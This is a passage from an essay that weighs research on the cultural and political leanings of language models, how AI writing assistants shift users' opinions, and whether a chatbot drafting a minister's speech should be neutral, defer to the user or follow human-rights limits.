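| Violations: African charter | 15.3% | 13.1% | 16.2% | 15.2% | 15.6% |

Zhou and colleagues conclude that there is a trade-off between being less WEIRD and respecting human rights, because the least WEIRD models, BLOOM and Qwen, were 2 to 4 percentage points more likely to violate those rights. That is true compared with GPT-4 under the Universal Declaration. But GPT-3.5 was at least as WEIRD as GPT-4 by these two measures, and its violation rate was almost the same as Qwen's. BLOOM also had fewer violations than GPT-3.5 under all three regional charters. The clearest pattern is that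 GPT-4 had the fewest violations under every document, which may have more to do with how OpenAI trained it than with how Western it is.

The violation counts are also uncertain. The judges agreed with human reviewers on 91 per cent of a sample of 150 answers, but if about 14 per cent of the sample were violations, a judge that never found any would have been right 86 per cent of the time. Some flagged answers were clearly objectionable, such as agreeing that a man who cannot father children is not a real man. But when asked how often opposition candidates are prevented from running in "this country", GPT-4 and BLOOM answered "fairly often", and this counted as a violation of political rights even though reporting an abuse does not imply approving of it.

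The study gives no separate result for post-materialism, and the Universal Declaration doesn't rank the four goals. It protects free expression and participation in government, but also personal security and an adequate standard of living. The minister's speech could therefore put fighting rising prices first without breaching any article. A speech that proposed banning peaceful protest to keep order would fail this standard, however popular the ban was.

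### Does the link with democracy settle the matter?

Inglehart and Welzel argued that self-expression values help to bring about democracy and keep it working, which would be a reason to prefer them. In their 2005 book, they reported a correlation of about 0.9, across about seventy countries, between a public's self-expression values and "effective democracy". They calculated effective democracy by taking a country's rating for civil and political rights and lowering it if officials were corrupt. For example, a country rated 90 out of 100 for rights and 50 out of 100 for the honesty of its officials would score 45.

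They argue that people who value choice demand freedom, which puts pressure on a government that allows less of it than its public wants. They found that countries where people wanted more freedom than their institutions allowed around 1990 tended to become more democratic afterwards.

Other political scientists dispute the direction of cause. Axel Hadenius and Jan Teorell objected in 2005 that honest administration is different from democracy. When they used conventional democracy ratings and controlled for how democratic countries already were, they found no clear effect of self-expression values. In 2017 Sirianne Dahlum and Carl Henrik Knutsen controlled for lasting differences between countries and for which countries had been surveyed. They also found no robust effect, but they did find some support for the idea that living in a democracy encourages self-expression values. Welzel, Inglehart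 and a colleague replied that values build up slowly while regimes change suddenly, so comparing short periods can miss the connection.

The correlation alone doesn't show which of these accounts is right, and wealth may contribute to both the values and the institutions. But even if Inglehart and Welzel are right about the cause, it doesn't follow that a model should be post-materialist. Their theory concerns what citizens demand from their rulers, and a chatbot that puts free speech first when writing a minister's speech doesn't make any citizen demand it.

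A materialist score also doesn't imply indifference to democracy. A voter who wants lower prices above all may be just as attached to free elections as a post-materialist voter. If most voters elect a government to bring prices down, a minister who does so is carrying out their democratic choice.

The link does give people who value democracy a reason to worry about models that belittle free speech or participation. That is a reason for a model to defend free speech and participation when they are threatened, but it can do so without always ranking them first.

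### Avoiding taking sides

The main argument for neutrality is that a single model may help millions of people write speeches, essays and letters, while a human adviser with strong opinions influences only a few clients. If the model leans the same way each time, it could shift public opinion without anyone having chosen that. This argument depends on whether a model's leaning affects its users.

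A model's leaning can affect users' views when researchers make it strong. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* describes two experiments with 2,582 participants, some of whom wrote about subjects such as the death penalty with an autocomplete tool that favoured one side. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* reports that the views of those who used the tool moved almost half a point towards its position on a five-point scale. Even people who accepted none of the tool's suggestions shifted, and a disclaimer about possible mistakes didn't prevent the shift.

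Such effects can last. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) found that short conversations with a persuasive chatbot changed people's moral judgements, and that the changes were slightly stronger at least two weeks later. In both studies, researchers designed the model to push people in a chosen direction. A model's default leaning is usually weaker and less consistent, so its effect may be much smaller.

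Some evidence comes from models that nobody instructed to lean. Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, asked 118 Indians and Americans to write about subjects such as their favourite food and festival. A random group received suggestions from GPT-4o, whose first suggestion for a festival was always Christmas. With the suggestions, the average similarity between Indian and American essays rose from 0.48 to 0.54, and Indians moved further towards the Americans' unaided style than Americans moved towards theirs. The study measured style and cultural detail, not changes in political priorities.

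Researchers compute similarity scores like these by converting each text into a list of numbers and comparing the lists. Liu and Shu (2026) showed in *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization* that some versions of this method mostly track how long the texts are. An earlier analysis of Reddit had suggested that conservatives' comments became more alike after late 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, while liberals' comments changed much less. When Liu and Shu replaced every comment with a random, unrelated one of similar length, 81 per cent of that difference remained.

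This is less of a problem for Agarwal and colleagues, whose four groups wrote essays of similar length. The researchers also trained a program to tell Indian from American writers. For emails to a boss, its accuracy fell from 83 per cent when people wrote without the suggestions to 60 per cent when they used them.

Observational evidence is weaker. *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity in the Age of Large Language Models* (2025) found that writing on Reddit, in academic papers and in news articles became more uniform in complexity after ChatGPT's release, but other changes in those years could have contributed.

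Neutrality can influence users as well. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026), 100 Americans wrote about whether money leads to happiness. Heavy use of a model was associated with an increase of nearly 70 per cent in essays that took no side. Participants chose how much to use the model, so those without a firm view may have relied on it more.

A second experiment by Abdulhai and colleagues avoids that problem. They had three models revise 86 essays on self-driving cars that students had written before ChatGPT existed. The students' own revisions changed the essays slightly and in various directions. The models made much larger changes, in much the same direction, even when told only to correct the grammar. Some of their edits softened or removed the writer's conclusion.

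Balanced conversation can change opinions too. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026), 59 per cent of people changed their opinion after talking to a chatbot that always disagreed with them, compared with 31 per cent of those who talked to a balanced one. The study had only 83 participants, and some might have changed their minds just by thinking about the subject for longer.

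The minister's request shows the limits of neutrality, because a speech about priorities has to put some goals ahead of others. Giving all four goals equal space would suit a public with an index score of 2, but her public scores 1.45. The chatbot could stay neutral by explaining the trade-offs of each choice and leaving the decision to her, but that would leave her without a speech.

Another possibility is a compromise between publics. Zhang and colleagues had their models of eight countries negotiate in pairs over disputed questions. When the American and Thai models debated, the results drifted towards the values of English-speaking countries. When each side was instead rewarded for keeping its principles while making proposals the other could accept, the results were close to halfway between the two. This might suit a statement that two governments have to sign, but the minister has no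 reason to compromise with Americans.

### Letting users choose

Adults disagree about values and are entitled to their own, and a model can write from almost any position on request. The chatbot could therefore ask the minister which goals she wants to put first. It could also write an equally good speech defending freedom of expression for an opposition politician who speaks for the 5 per cent, and no developer would have to decide which politician is right.

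This works only if users have a choice and know it. Agarwal and colleagues point out that autocomplete tools built into email or word processors usually offer no way to set the model's values. People also may not notice a reason to change them. In the experiments with biased autocomplete, about three-quarters of those who received suggestions called them reasonable and balanced. Most users will therefore get the default, which developers still have to choose.

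User choice also needs a limit, because users are not the only people affected. If the minister asked for a speech to justify jailing journalists, her consent would not protect the journalists. Human rights are more useful for deciding what a model should refuse than for deciding which legitimate goal it should put first.
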